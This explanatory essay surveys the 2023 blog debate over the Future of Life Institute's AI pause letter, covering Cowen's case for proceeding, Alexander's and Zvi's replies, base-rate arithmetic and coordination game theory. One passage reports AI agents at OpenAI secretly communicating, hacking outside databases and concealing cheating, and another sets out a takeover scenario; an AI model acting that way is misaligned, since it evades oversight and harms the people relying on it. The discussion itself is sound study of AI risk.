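# Economist and rationalist blog arguments over the 2023 AI pause letter

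## The letter and the bloggers who argued about it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. No major laboratory did so, but the letter started a long argument, much of it on blogs. The economist Tyler Cowen led the opposition to the letter. Most of his opponents came from the rationalist community, the writers and readers around the website LessWrong and related blogs, who try to reason explicitly with probabilities and had been discussing the dangers of AI for well over a decade. The two sides disagreed over whether a pause was wise, whether anyone could make it work and, later, whether signing the letter showed that a person took the danger seriously.

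### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's main request in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was that all AI laboratories immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the language model OpenAI had released two weeks before. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

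The signatories also wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write safety protocols together for designing and developing advanced AI. Outside experts would audit how the laboratories applied the protocols, and any system that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers would meanwhile turn to making existing systems more accurate, more transparent and easier to interpret.

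A longer list was for policymakers. It included:

- new regulatory authorities for AI, and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking, to help people tell real material from synthetic
- auditing and certification of AI systems
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

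The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), first published on 31 March, acknowledged that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and described the pause as a way to channel political will towards it. It also said that companies could keep selling systems already on the market, and that most AI research would continue because only a very small number of developers could train anything larger than GPT-4.

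The signatories asked whether people should let machines fill information channels with propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs, build nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace humans, or risk losing control of civilisation. Such decisions, they wrote, "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They cited OpenAI's recent statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and said that point had come. They named human cloning and gain-of-function research among the precedents for a pause. The staff added another in the FAQ, the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some recombinant-DNA experiments worked out rules for doing them safely.

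### Three terms

"More powerful than GPT-4" has no unit attached, and the Future of Life Institute took up the difficulty in its FAQ. Its proposed yardstick was training compute: the number of calculations that go into training a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A government could set a number and forbid any training run above it. For language models like OpenAI's, a common rule of thumb gives the figure as

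C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI did not publish the matching numbers for GPT-4, so outsiders could only estimate where the letter's line lay. Compute is also an imperfect stand-in for capability. Researchers keep finding methods that get the same performance from fewer calculations, a process known as algorithmic progress, and a fixed limit therefore permits more capable models as the years go by. A training run at or beyond the capability of the best existing models is a frontier training run, and those were the runs the signatories wanted to stop.

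Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. This is hard because the makers train a modern model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and a model might score well for reasons its makers did not intend and cannot see.

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out, or survives but permanently loses control of its future. The rationalists worry most that failed alignment will lead to this, because somebody will build an AI system more capable than people and nobody will be able to correct it.

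The letter covers propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of civilisation. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Zvi saw this mixture as the letter's most obvious weakness, though he was confident that the drafters had done it on purpose. He proposed using "AI safety" for concerns about propaganda and jobs, and "AI NotKillEveryoneism" for concerns about existential risk. The bloggers argued almost entirely about existential risk.

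### Who wrote it and who signed

Staff at the Future of Life Institute drafted the letter. According to the institute, they consulted the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, and the other signatories first saw the text when they were invited to sign. Elon Musk's signature attracted the most attention. Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, described the institute as "funded and advised by" him, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* put the Musk Foundation's 2021 contribution at about 3.5 million euros, the largest from any listed donor.

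On 29 March Hendrix reported more than 1,000 signatures, and Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100. Besides Musk, the signers included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Other signers included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the politician Andrew Yang, Skype's co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) gave a count of more than 30,000. A 2026 copy of the letter's page gives 31,810, so nearly all the signatures date from the first six months.

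Some early signatures were false. Somebody shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to publish it, and pranksters added names through a form that did not yet check them. PC Gamer mentions Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, among the supposed signatories. The institute then began to verify new entries and vouched for the prominent names at the top of the list.

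Some of the genuine signatories also did not fully agree with the letter. Zvi noted that Leahy signed despite disagreeing with parts of the text, and that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment, signed because he thought the letter was a step in the right direction, though it did not go far enough for him.

Much of the early criticism came from people who played little part in the blog dispute. *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) collected the objections of the first day or so. The linguist Emily Bender, whose work is the first reference in the letter, accused the drafters of hype that helps companies sell their products. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, complained that the proposal did nothing about existing harms, such as misinformation and the unpaid use of artists'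 work. The computer scientist Andrew Ng objected to government intervention in a technology that officials did not understand. Ng's objection recurs among the bloggers, but Bender's mostly does not, because Cowen and his opponents agreed from the start that AI would soon change the world a great deal.

### The writers

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, co-founded Marginal Revolution, a popular economics blog (*Tyler Cowen*, Book Haven, Stanford). He reposted so many arguments against the letter in its first days that Zvi described him as "the de facto opposition leader". His grant programme, Emergent Ventures, had paid for some alignment work, and he was not hostile to safety research.

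Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, the successor to his blog Slate Star Codex and probably the most widely read blog to come out of the rationalist community. Zvi Mowshowitz, usually called Zvi, is a former trader and professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. He writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, where he tends to answer other people's posts paragraph by paragraph. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He has argued for longer than almost anyone that advanced AI is likely to kill everybody, and he did not sign the letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too short.

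Matthew Barnett was then a researcher at Epoch, an organisation that measures trends in AI. He published mainly on forums and social media and had much the same readers as the rationalists, but he was sceptical of the letter from its first day. He later became one of the more careful critics of a long pause.

Two of the writers fit neither camp. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist best known for his work on quantum computing, writes the blog Shtetl-Optimized. He was spending the year at OpenAI, the company the letter most obviously concerned, to work on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be*, he said that he spoke only for himself, that some of his OpenAI colleagues had argued forcefully for slowing down, and that he could imagine backing a pause but would not yet sign. Robin Hanson is an economist in Cowen's own department,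 and his doubts about AI catastrophe put him nearer to Cowen. But he has had ties to the rationalists since their community began. Yudkowsky wrote for Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, before starting LessWrong, and in 2008 the two argued there at length about how suddenly AI might overtake people.

Rationalists disagreed about the letter. Stein-Perlman (2023) posted the text, under the title *FLI open letter*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion board of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and shares many members with the rationalists. Most commenters there welcomed it, some with reservations about the timing and the unchecked signatures. One commenter, Tristan Williams, described the comments on LessWrong as generally "brutal", and another thought that LessWrong readers trusted governments less than he did.

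### The order of events

The first exchanges overlapped within a few days, and the opening contribution came before the letter was public.

- **27 March 2023.** Cowen posted *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), his case for going ahead with AI. It does not mention the letter. The Free Press, an online newspaper, reprinted it in early May, lightly edited, as Cowen's *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023).
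- **28–29 March.** The letter became public. The institute's page carries the date 22 March, and the institute counts the six months from then, but Stein-Perlman's copy went up at 04:04 on 29 March (still the evening of the 28th in California, if the forum's clock runs on universal time). Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from the research institute that Bengio founded, also gives 29 March as the day he signed.
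- **The days that followed.** Zvi had already answered Cowen's essay line by line in *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn*, and he now turned to the letter, on balance in its favour. Cowen published a direct reply to the letter on Marginal Revolution. Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, went after the reasoning in Cowen's essay and left the letter out of it. Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for a complete shutdown. Aaronson's post dates itself to the week before Passover, which began on the evening of 5 April that year.
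- **12 April.** The institute published its policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*.
- **September 2023.** The six months ran out on the 22nd by the institute's count. In a statement for the occasion Marcus told the Future of Life Institute that there had been plenty of talk and no new laws. The Effective Altruism Forum held an organised debate on pausing AI that month, and Barnett was among the contributors.
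- **5 October 2023.** Alexander summarised that debate on Astral Codex Ten and sorted the positions into five groups. The date comes from *FLI*, an index page to the blog's archive.
- **September 2025.** The institute's website gives this as the date of its Statement on Superintelligence, superintelligence being AI that far exceeds human ability. The signatories wanted a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. By 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.
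- **September 2026.** World leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race towards superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute replied on the 24th that it welcomed calls for "pacing" and coordination but that the situation required practical solutions.

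## Cowen's case for going ahead and the dispute over uncertainty

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, Cowen argues from the history of technology and from what he thinks people can and cannot know about the future. He says almost nothing about how AI systems work. Alexander and Zvi both attacked his argument about what people can know. Much of the dispute is about what people should do about a danger when nobody knows how likely it is, a question older than AI.

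### The argument in seven premises

The essay is a blog post of about a thousand words, and Cowen does not set it out step by step. In logical order, and at its strongest, his case runs like this:

1. Nobody foresaw what fire, the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to. People can forecast the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly. They have never been good at the medium or long term.
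2. AI is a radical technology too, so nobody can foresee its effects either. Cowen names Yudkowsky and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the people who cannot.
3. The right response is therefore "radical agnosticism". Every specific scenario is unlikely, and extinction is one specific scenario among a great many.
4. Long argument makes people gloomier than the evidence warrants. Destroying is easier than creating, so a story that ends in destruction is quick to tell, while a story in which a transformed world still hangs together needs a great many parts.
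5. Radical technologies have done more good than harm. The printing press helped to bring on the Wars of Religion and spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and anyone replaying history would still choose to have it.
6. Standing still is not on offer. Most living Americans have known only physical safety under American hegemony and an absence of radical technological change. AI is ending the second condition, and events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end the first. People will face radical uncertainty whatever they decide about AI.
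7. With AI they at least get something for their trouble: cheap intelligence, help against other existential risks, and a longer American lead over China.

Cowen concludes that "we should take the plunge", and that in practice Americans already have.

Cowen writes that at some point a person's "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" should pull them away from arguments about doom. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. Economists also draw on Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they don't. Read in this tradition, Cowen is arguing that a long chain of plausible steps is poor evidence that AI is dangerous, without claiming to have evidence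 that it is safe.

Cowen makes fun of a "nine-part argument" built on concepts from old LessWrong posts, and such an argument may deserve suspicion. If each of nine independent steps has an 80% chance of being right, and the conclusion needs all of them, the conclusion has about a 13% chance of being right (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13). A reader who found every step convincing would probably feel surer than that, though even 13% is a very high probability for the death of everybody.

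The point about gloom is weaker. Stories of destruction may well be easier to tell, which is a reason to discount the conclusion, but it doesn't show by how much. Cowen also describes a bias in the other direction in the same essay. He thinks most people are psychologically unable to imagine living through radical change, which could make them complacent as easily as afraid.

Cowen's seven premises make up two arguments. The first four concern how much weight to give predictions of extinction. The last three concern what to do, and they might hold even if somebody knew the odds. The two arguments are in tension. If nobody can foresee the medium-term effects of AI, then Cowen cannot foresee that the good will "considerably outweigh the bad" or that AI will prolong American hegemony, yet he expects both. He could answer that these are broad judgements from history, not specific scenarios. But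 if he may make broad judgements about AI, his opponents may also make them, as Zvi did.

Even friendly readers doubted that the recent past was so calm. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2023) called the essay "very good" but strongly disagreed with one premise, because he thought people had been living with radical technological change for more than a decade. Zvi pointed out that he had gone from rotary telephones to a life spent mostly online, and that in March 2020 the pandemic had changed daily life faster than anything he could find in history, almost entirely for the worse. These objections weaken Cowen's view that a long period of calm is only now ending, but if anything they support his claim that change will continue whatever anyone does about AI.

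When the letter appeared, Cowen responded in a separate Marginal Revolution post, *The permanent pause?* (2023). He objected that the signatories offered few practical alternatives, that regulation seldom works well even in simpler fields, and that they had ignored national security and public choice (the study of how politicians and officials respond to their own incentives). He also doubted that laboratories could stop progress and still improve safety testing, suspected that a temporary pause would become permanent, and took the petition as some evidence that its signers were poor forecasters. A few days later, in his Bloomberg column *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023), he added that a pause would politicise AI development and might drive talent away from innovative American companies.

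### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Alexander's reply to the essay, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, begins with a caricature of someone who argues that because a situation is completely uncertain and nobody can predict anything about it, it will be fine. Alexander calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. He says people had long committed it about human-level AI, not worrying because nobody knew when it would arrive. AI then progressed faster than most people expected. He estimated the existential risk at 33%, so he thought a good outcome was more likely than not, but he added that the argument would still be a bad one even if AI never did any harm.

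He tried to find a better version of Cowen's reasoning and came up with three candidates.

On the first reading of his argument, Cowen relies on a base rate, the frequency with which something has happened in similar cases. Things that kill all of humanity are very rare, and uncertainty means that nobody has a strong argument for moving away from that frequency, so the estimated chance that AI will do so should stay very low. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, and nobody would find that reassuring. He thinks there is no base rate for AI that surpasses people, just as there is none for alien starships.

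One can invent a base rate for AI wiping out humanity, and the result depends on which past events are counted. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none has wiped out humanity, which suggests a rate of about 0%. But by Alexander's count, a species has also given rise to a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, from australopithecus onwards, and the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests about 100%. People on LessWrong call trading such comparisons "reference class tennis" and advise against it. Choosing between the two rates requires an argument that one class fits AI better, and Alexander complains that Cowen has not given one.

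How much hangs on the choice? Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating from a short record, gives

P = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of past cases and k is the number in which the event happened. With a hundred inventions and no extinctions this comes to 1/102, or about 1%. With twelve successor species and twelve extinctions it comes to 13/14, or about 93%. A person who is unsure which class AI belongs to can average the two, weighted by how far he trusts each. To arrive at Alexander's 33% he would have to be about 65% confident that AI is one more invention. To get below 5% he would have to be about 96% confident. These sums are only an illustration, but they do suggest that Cowen needs to be very sure of his comparison with the printing press, and being very sure of things is what he advises against.

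Neither record is good data, though. If an invention had killed everybody, nobody would be left to count it, so humanity's clean record is less comforting than it looks. Alexander's record of species is even weaker evidence. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* overlapped in East Africa for hundreds of thousands of years, some of the other successions may be a single population slowly changing, and many people today carry Neanderthal DNA. These ancestors also didn't design their successors, test them, or choose what they would learn. Some of these flaws don't hurt Alexander's argument, because he offered the second base rate mainly to show how easy it is to produce one. But a critic who thinks inventions are plainly the better comparison will not accept that the two base rates are evenly matched.

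On the second reading, Cowen argues that extinction is one of a hundred things that could happen, so its chance is 1%. Alexander responds by returning to his starship example. The aliens might be scientists or missionaries, or they might be long dead. They might want uranium for their reactor or be on their way to colonise Venus. By listing enough of these possibilities, he could bring the chance of an attack below any figure he liked. This method wrongly treats all the scenarios as equally specific and equally likely.

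Cowen's wording invites this reading. He writes, "All the possibilities are distant", and includes extinction among them. But the probabilities of many unlikely outcomes can add up to a large one. If there are a thousand detailed futures for AI, each with a chance of one in a thousand, and people die out in three hundred of them, the risk of extinction is 30%.

The third candidate is a rule that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compares this to the early weeks of the coronavirus outbreak. By his account, doctors said there was "no evidence" that the virus could pass between people, but nobody had studied the matter. People took the doctors to mean that the virus did not spread, and resisted quarantines because of it.

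Cowen could fairly reject all three. He never wrote that AI would be fine, and Alexander admits he had trouble working out the strong version. But Cowen moves from "nobody can predict this" to "this particular prediction should not impress you very much", and the first claim is not enough to support the second.

The alien comparison can also support the other side. In Mounk's September 2026 interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur and Stanford lecturer, likened extinction by AI to the possibility that aliens land tomorrow. He could not rule it out, but people do not worry about aliens because the chance appears to be low. In Alexander's version, astronomers are already tracking the alien ship, while in Kaplan's nobody has seen any aliens. Choosing between the two versions requires evidence from AI itself about whether dangerous AI is visibly on its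 way, so the analogy cannot settle the dispute.

### Does ignorance give a number?

Alexander wanted Cowen to name a probability, and asked whether "distant possibility" meant 33%, 1%, or the 5–10% that the median AI researcher had given in a survey by Katja Grace. He suspected that Cowen liked the phrase because it let him avoid estimating the risk without being accused of dismissing it.

The demand is fair, but meeting it would settle less than Alexander implies. He says he has thought about the question a lot and arrived at 33%, but he does not show how in this post. Many people doubt that such figures mean anything. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, from September 2026, compares them to late-night talk in a dormitory, because the people who give them have no framework for working them out.

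Sceptics can reject numerical estimates of AI risk and still examine the details. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* derides the figures people give for "p(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. But the article says that its two authors learned from years of criticising predictions of environmental apocalypse to examine closely the supposed pathways to disaster, the assumptions and the mathematics. It does this for an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI secretly used message boards to communicate, hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating. It finds little sign that the agents had wills of their own, but still considers the episode a reason for concern. Cowen advised his readers not to take the bait when people argue about the details of AI technology, but the article shows that sceptics at least as suspicious of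 doom as he is can learn from those details.

Alexander ends with his own rule that if you have no idea whether a statement is true, you should give it a probability of 50%. His example is the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" Anyone who has a different number, he says, must have reasons for it and should present them.

Giving equal probabilities to possibilities one knows nothing about fails as a general rule, because there is more than one way to divide them up. Suppose that AI will either kill everyone, leave people alive but no longer in charge, or leave them in charge. Someone who knows nothing could give each outcome 50%, but exactly one of them must happen, so the probabilities must add up to 100%, not 150%. Dividing the probability evenly gives each outcome a third. If the person then splits the last outcome into a rich version and a poor one and divides evenly again, the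 chance of extinction drops to a quarter, although they have learned nothing about AI.

Philosophers call this even sharing the principle of indifference. The difficulty with it is old, and it also arises with continuous quantities. If all we know about a factory's cubes is that their sides are at most one metre long, spreading belief evenly over lengths gives a 1/2 chance that the next cube has a side shorter than half a metre. But a cube with sides of half a metre has a volume of one eighth of a cubic metre, so spreading belief evenly over volumes gives a chance of 1/8.

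Alexander himself had made nearly the same complaint a few paragraphs earlier about people who count alien scenarios. A yes-or-no question also divides up the future, into two possibilities instead of a hundred.

Alexander's case does not depend on the rule. He did not use it to reach his 33% estimate, and people know more about AI than about bloxors. He needs only the more modest claim that ignorance alone cannot justify a *small* probability, and that claim still holds. Someone who calls extinction a "distant possibility" from ignorance alone has already divided the future into many outcomes and counted extinction as just one of them, and that division needs a defence.

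A consistent agnostic might give a range, such as 1% to 50%, instead of a single figure. He would then need a way to make decisions with a range. The cautious method is to compare the worst case for each option, and he would then go ahead only if the worst case for holding back looked just as bad.

Someone unsure of the risk might also try to find out more. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. With so much at stake, he wanted as many people as possible to think about the question. He adds that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This calculation depends on how much they can change the risk,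 not on whether the total risk is 1% or 50%. Cowen is closer to this position than the tone of his essay suggests, since he favours work on alignment and has funded some, but he does not support slowing AI development while that work goes on.

### Zvi on what counts as a specific scenario

In his reply to the essay, Zvi conceded that the printing press was good, along with nearly every other invention of the past ten thousand years. He said that most technologies societies have suppressed were probably good too, with exceptions such as biological weapons. He would nearly always side with Cowen on technologies that were not themselves intelligent. He read the essay as an application of Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments*, in which, by Zvi's account, economic growth matters more than almost everything because nobody can foresee the distant effects of anything else.

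Zvi disagrees with Cowen over the word "specific". He uses fire as an example. Nobody could have predicted the details of what followed, he says, but an observer might have guessed that humans would harness more and more of nature, multiply, come to dominate the Earth, and destroy much of what other animals value. That broad prediction would have been correct. He thinks the Greeks had much the same idea in the myth of Prometheus, where the gods forbid humans to have fire because they foresee that humans will end up in charge.

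Zvi means his forecast for AI to be equally broad. Somebody builds systems that are more intelligent than people, work faster and can copy themselves, and then somebody gives one of them an ambitious goal. Users were already trying to do this in 2023 with programs that turned GPT into an agent, a system that acts on its own to complete a task. Control over the future is useful for almost any ambitious goal, so unless something prevents it, the system takes control and very little of what people value survives. Zvi finds some of the many detailed versions of this quite likely, but he says his worry does not depend on any one of them. For the same reason, he did not think Cowen's account of people who argue their way into gloom described him. He could hardly remember anyone basing a case on the fact that destroying is easier than creating.

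He also argued that a true agnostic about what is coming should expect it to be bad, because most possible arrangements of matter contain nothing that people would care about and most possible minds do not share human values. In his view, the world seems to suit humans because human intelligence has been shaping it without an intelligent opponent.

This last argument has the same fault as Alexander's 50% rule. It treats all possible minds as equally likely, but AI developers train their systems on human writing and reward the behaviour they like, which makes some minds more likely than others. That training may not be enough. Whether it is enough is roughly the alignment problem, and no one can answer that question by counting possible minds.

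The argument that intelligence leads to control does not need any counting, and it is a better argument. Its weak points are more ordinary. For example, Zvi assumes that such a system would have the power to seize control, which a sceptic could dispute with evidence about what AI systems can do and how well people can contain them. That debate would be useful, but Cowen replied in 2023 that arguing back on those terms was the wrong response.

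### If standing still is impossible

Cowen expected readers to object that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answered that the calm of recent decades will end anyway, so staying on the ground is not an option and people should ask what they can gain from the upheaval.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander quotes Cowen's passage calling extinction one distant possibility among many, then skips to the passage about taking the plunge. He leaves out the paragraphs about the plane, the end of stasis and the benefits of AI. The argument in those paragraphs does not depend on the risk being unknown, since someone who put the danger at exactly 10% could still think the alternatives were worse. The name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" therefore fits about half of Cowen's case, and people who read only Alexander's post would not know about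 the other half.

The closest Alexander comes to a reply is a joke at the end. Cowen had written that Americans designed or tolerated a decentralised society so that they could take the plunge. Alexander calls this nonsense. He says they designed it "for excellence at strangling innovation", and that now at last there is a problem only obstructionists and overactive regulators can solve. The serious point is that a country that makes it so hard to build things can presumably slow AI down if it wants to.

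Zvi accepted the premise. He saw no prospect of ongoing stasis and did not expect anyone to prevent GPT-5. But he would not board a plane with only a 90% chance of landing, and if someone told him that everybody would have to fly one day, he would start working on aircraft safety.

Let p₁ be the chance of extinction if laboratories go straight ahead, p₂ the chance if they first wait and prepare, and q the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. For small probabilities, waiting makes extinction less likely when

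p₁ − p₂ > q

The end of stasis means that q is above zero, but it does not show how much a delay would change the risk (p₁ − p₂), which is what the plane's passengers want to know. Alexander's 33% does not show this either, because it is an estimate of the total risk. A full comparison would also have to count the benefits lost by waiting.

Zvi's answer also has a gap, because he can work on a safer plane only if nobody else takes off first with everyone on board. The editor who introduced the Free Press reprint of Cowen's essay took its message to be that nobody can or will stop AI, so the only question left is how to harness it. If that is right, the preparation has to happen while AI development continues. Whether it is right depends on governments and rival laboratories, and radical agnosticism does not help answer that question.

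Cowen also asked what kind of civilisation turns away from more intelligence. Zvi replied, "The kind of civilization that wants to survive". He said he would be delighted to make people or their children more intelligent, but he did not think that building alien minds nobody could control was the same project.

### What Cowen has said since

In May 2023 Cowen discussed AI risk on EconTalk, Russ Roberts's economics podcast. According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023), he argued that the worriers needed a more convincing case, and that they were too ready to give up freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that was far from certain. He told the magazine The Point, as cited in *Tyler Cowen*, that he had "never been convinced" that AI would destroy the world. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten called this type of answer "null hypothesis football",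 in which each side tries to leave the other with the burden of proof, one assuming there is no risk until somebody proves it and the other assuming there is a risk until somebody proves safety.

Cowen has also complained that in about twenty years of discussion nobody had produced a proper model of existential risk from AI. Rationalists pointed to Ajeya Cotra's and Tom Davidson's models, but those mainly estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how fast it will improve, rather than whether it will kill anyone, so the complaint is partly justified. But if nobody can foresee the medium-term effects of a radical technology, as the essay argues, a model of those effects should not persuade Cowen either.

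Cowen's later writing is mostly about adjusting to AI. Cowen (2024) judged in *The death of the AI safety movement?* that the movement had probably peaked with the pause letter. Cowen and Balwit (2025) predicted in *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?* an age of flourishing together with a crisis over what it means to be a person. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a speech in which Cowen said that AI would change most jobs without causing mass unemployment, and that the hard part would be adapting psychologically and socially.

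Cowen later gave a fiscal version of the argument that standing still is impossible. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) summarizes a keynote in which he calls AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis, which implies that going without AI would bring its own trouble. According to the summary, he also expects human bottlenecks to limit the gain in annual economic growth to about half a percentage point, from 2% to 2.5%. That would shorten the time an economy takes to double from about 35 years to about 28. But this numerical forecast is in tension with Cowen's own claim that no one is good at making medium-term predictions about radical technologies.

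By 2026 Cowen was himself asking people who fear AI for numerical predictions that an investor could use, and asking why they did not short the market (bet on a fall in share prices). In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) replied that most of the investment advice he had heard from worriers was bullish, and that "buy Nvidia" had paid off well. Worriers and optimists both expect AI to become enormously powerful, and that matters more to an investor than the chance of extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet after extinction. Yglesias did find it "a little embarrassing" that the two views were so hard to tell apart.

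Interest rates may be a better test than share prices. People who expect to be dead or far richer in ten years have less reason to save, so if enough people expected either, long-term rates should rise. Ordinary rates would suggest that most investors expect neither catastrophe nor a sudden boom. Liron Shapira, who is firmly on the worried side, called his chapter on the subject "Where Cowen Has Me" in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. But interest rates are evidence of what investors believe, and investors face the same uncertainty about the effects of AI as everybody else.

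## The case for six months as a first step

Zvi supported the letter even though he expected the pause itself to have "very little impact on the pace of progress". OpenAI and Google could keep collecting data, fine-tuning their models (further training that shapes how a finished model behaves) and connecting them to other software. They could use the spare computing power on the models they already had, then train the next one six months later with the methods they had improved in the meantime. The notes to *[Interview w/ Zvi Mowshowitz] Should we halt progress in AI?*, a podcast interview he gave soon afterwards, include his estimate that the pause would delay GPT-5 by less than six months. He argued that the small effect also meant that anyone who called the pause a disaster for progress had misunderstood the proposal or the industry, or was lying, unless he had misunderstood them himself.

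### Practice in coordination

Zvi wanted the pause because it would make the laboratories agree on something and carry it out while the stakes were still fairly low. He thought the biggest barrier to coordination was often that nobody believed anyone else would go along. Staff at the Future of Life Institute similarly believed that the leading laboratories would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep training, and that a public commitment from all of them would relieve that pressure.

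Game theorists call this kind of problem an assurance game. Suppose a laboratory values a joint pause at a, a race at r, and pausing alone while the others race at s, with a > r > s. If p is the chance that all the others pause, the laboratory does better by pausing when

p > (r − s) / (a − s)

With a = 10, r = 5 and s = 0, a laboratory should pause if it thinks the others are more likely than not to do the same. The numbers are invented, but they show why trust matters and why it helps to have few participants. If each laboratory is 90% likely to keep its word, independently of the rest, the probability that all the others pause is 73% for a laboratory in a group of four, but only 39% in a group of ten, so a laboratory in the larger group should race.

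This argument assumes that a laboratory prefers a joint pause to racing ahead while the others pause. If it would rather race ahead, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round more trust only makes cheating more tempting. Outsiders had little evidence about which option the laboratories preferred. The interview notes offer some grounds for hope. According to the notes, every major laboratory employed people who took the dangers at least somewhat seriously, and none would have to give up much profit, because existing models could still earn so much.

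There were few participants. Zvi counted at most four places that could train anything beyond GPT-4 within six months. In May, Altman told a Senate hearing that oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train and deploy such models (GeekWire, *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*, 2023). That number could grow, which was a reason to start soon. A commenter under Stein-Perlman's copy of the letter on LessWrong thought a pause was feasible in 2023 because so few organisations could do a large training run, but was unsure whether it still would be a year later.

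Zvi also thought the signatories were right to target the training of frontier models, and he could not see what else any prohibition could apply to. Training such a model is slow and expensive, and takes specialised chips, good data and a lot of expertise. Once the model exists, small groups can build on it cheaply. He saw almost no hope of controlling what people did with a model like Meta's Llama, which was already circulating freely.

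But the stage that is easiest to limit may not be the one that matters most, and Zvi's point about enforcement does not address this objection. Another LessWrong commenter, who was very worried about AI and wanted it to come later, refused to sign for this reason. The commenter thought that in 2023 research was bringing dangerous AI closer and scaling was not yet doing so. A laboratory barred from using more computing power will have its staff work on getting more out of the power it has, which is the opposite of what the commenter wanted.

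Zvi's argument about timing is stronger. He agreed with the physicist Jess Riedel that people who want coordination later should start now, even if it is in some sense too early, because waiting until it no longer is would be too late. His example was the test that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran to see whether GPT-4 might be dangerous. He thought the test was nearly useless as protection, because the model OpenAI released was substantially more capable than the one tested, and less than two weeks after the release OpenAI gave it plug-ins, which let it use other software. He still valued the test as practice for one that would matter.

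A rehearsal can teach people procedures, such as who checks the training runs, what counts as a breach, and whom to call. It reveals much less about their willingness to stop. If a laboratory gives up almost nothing by pausing, its agreement is weak evidence of what it will do when stopping means losing the market to a rival. Zvi's two main claims, that the pause would require little sacrifice and that it would build trust, are therefore somewhat in tension.

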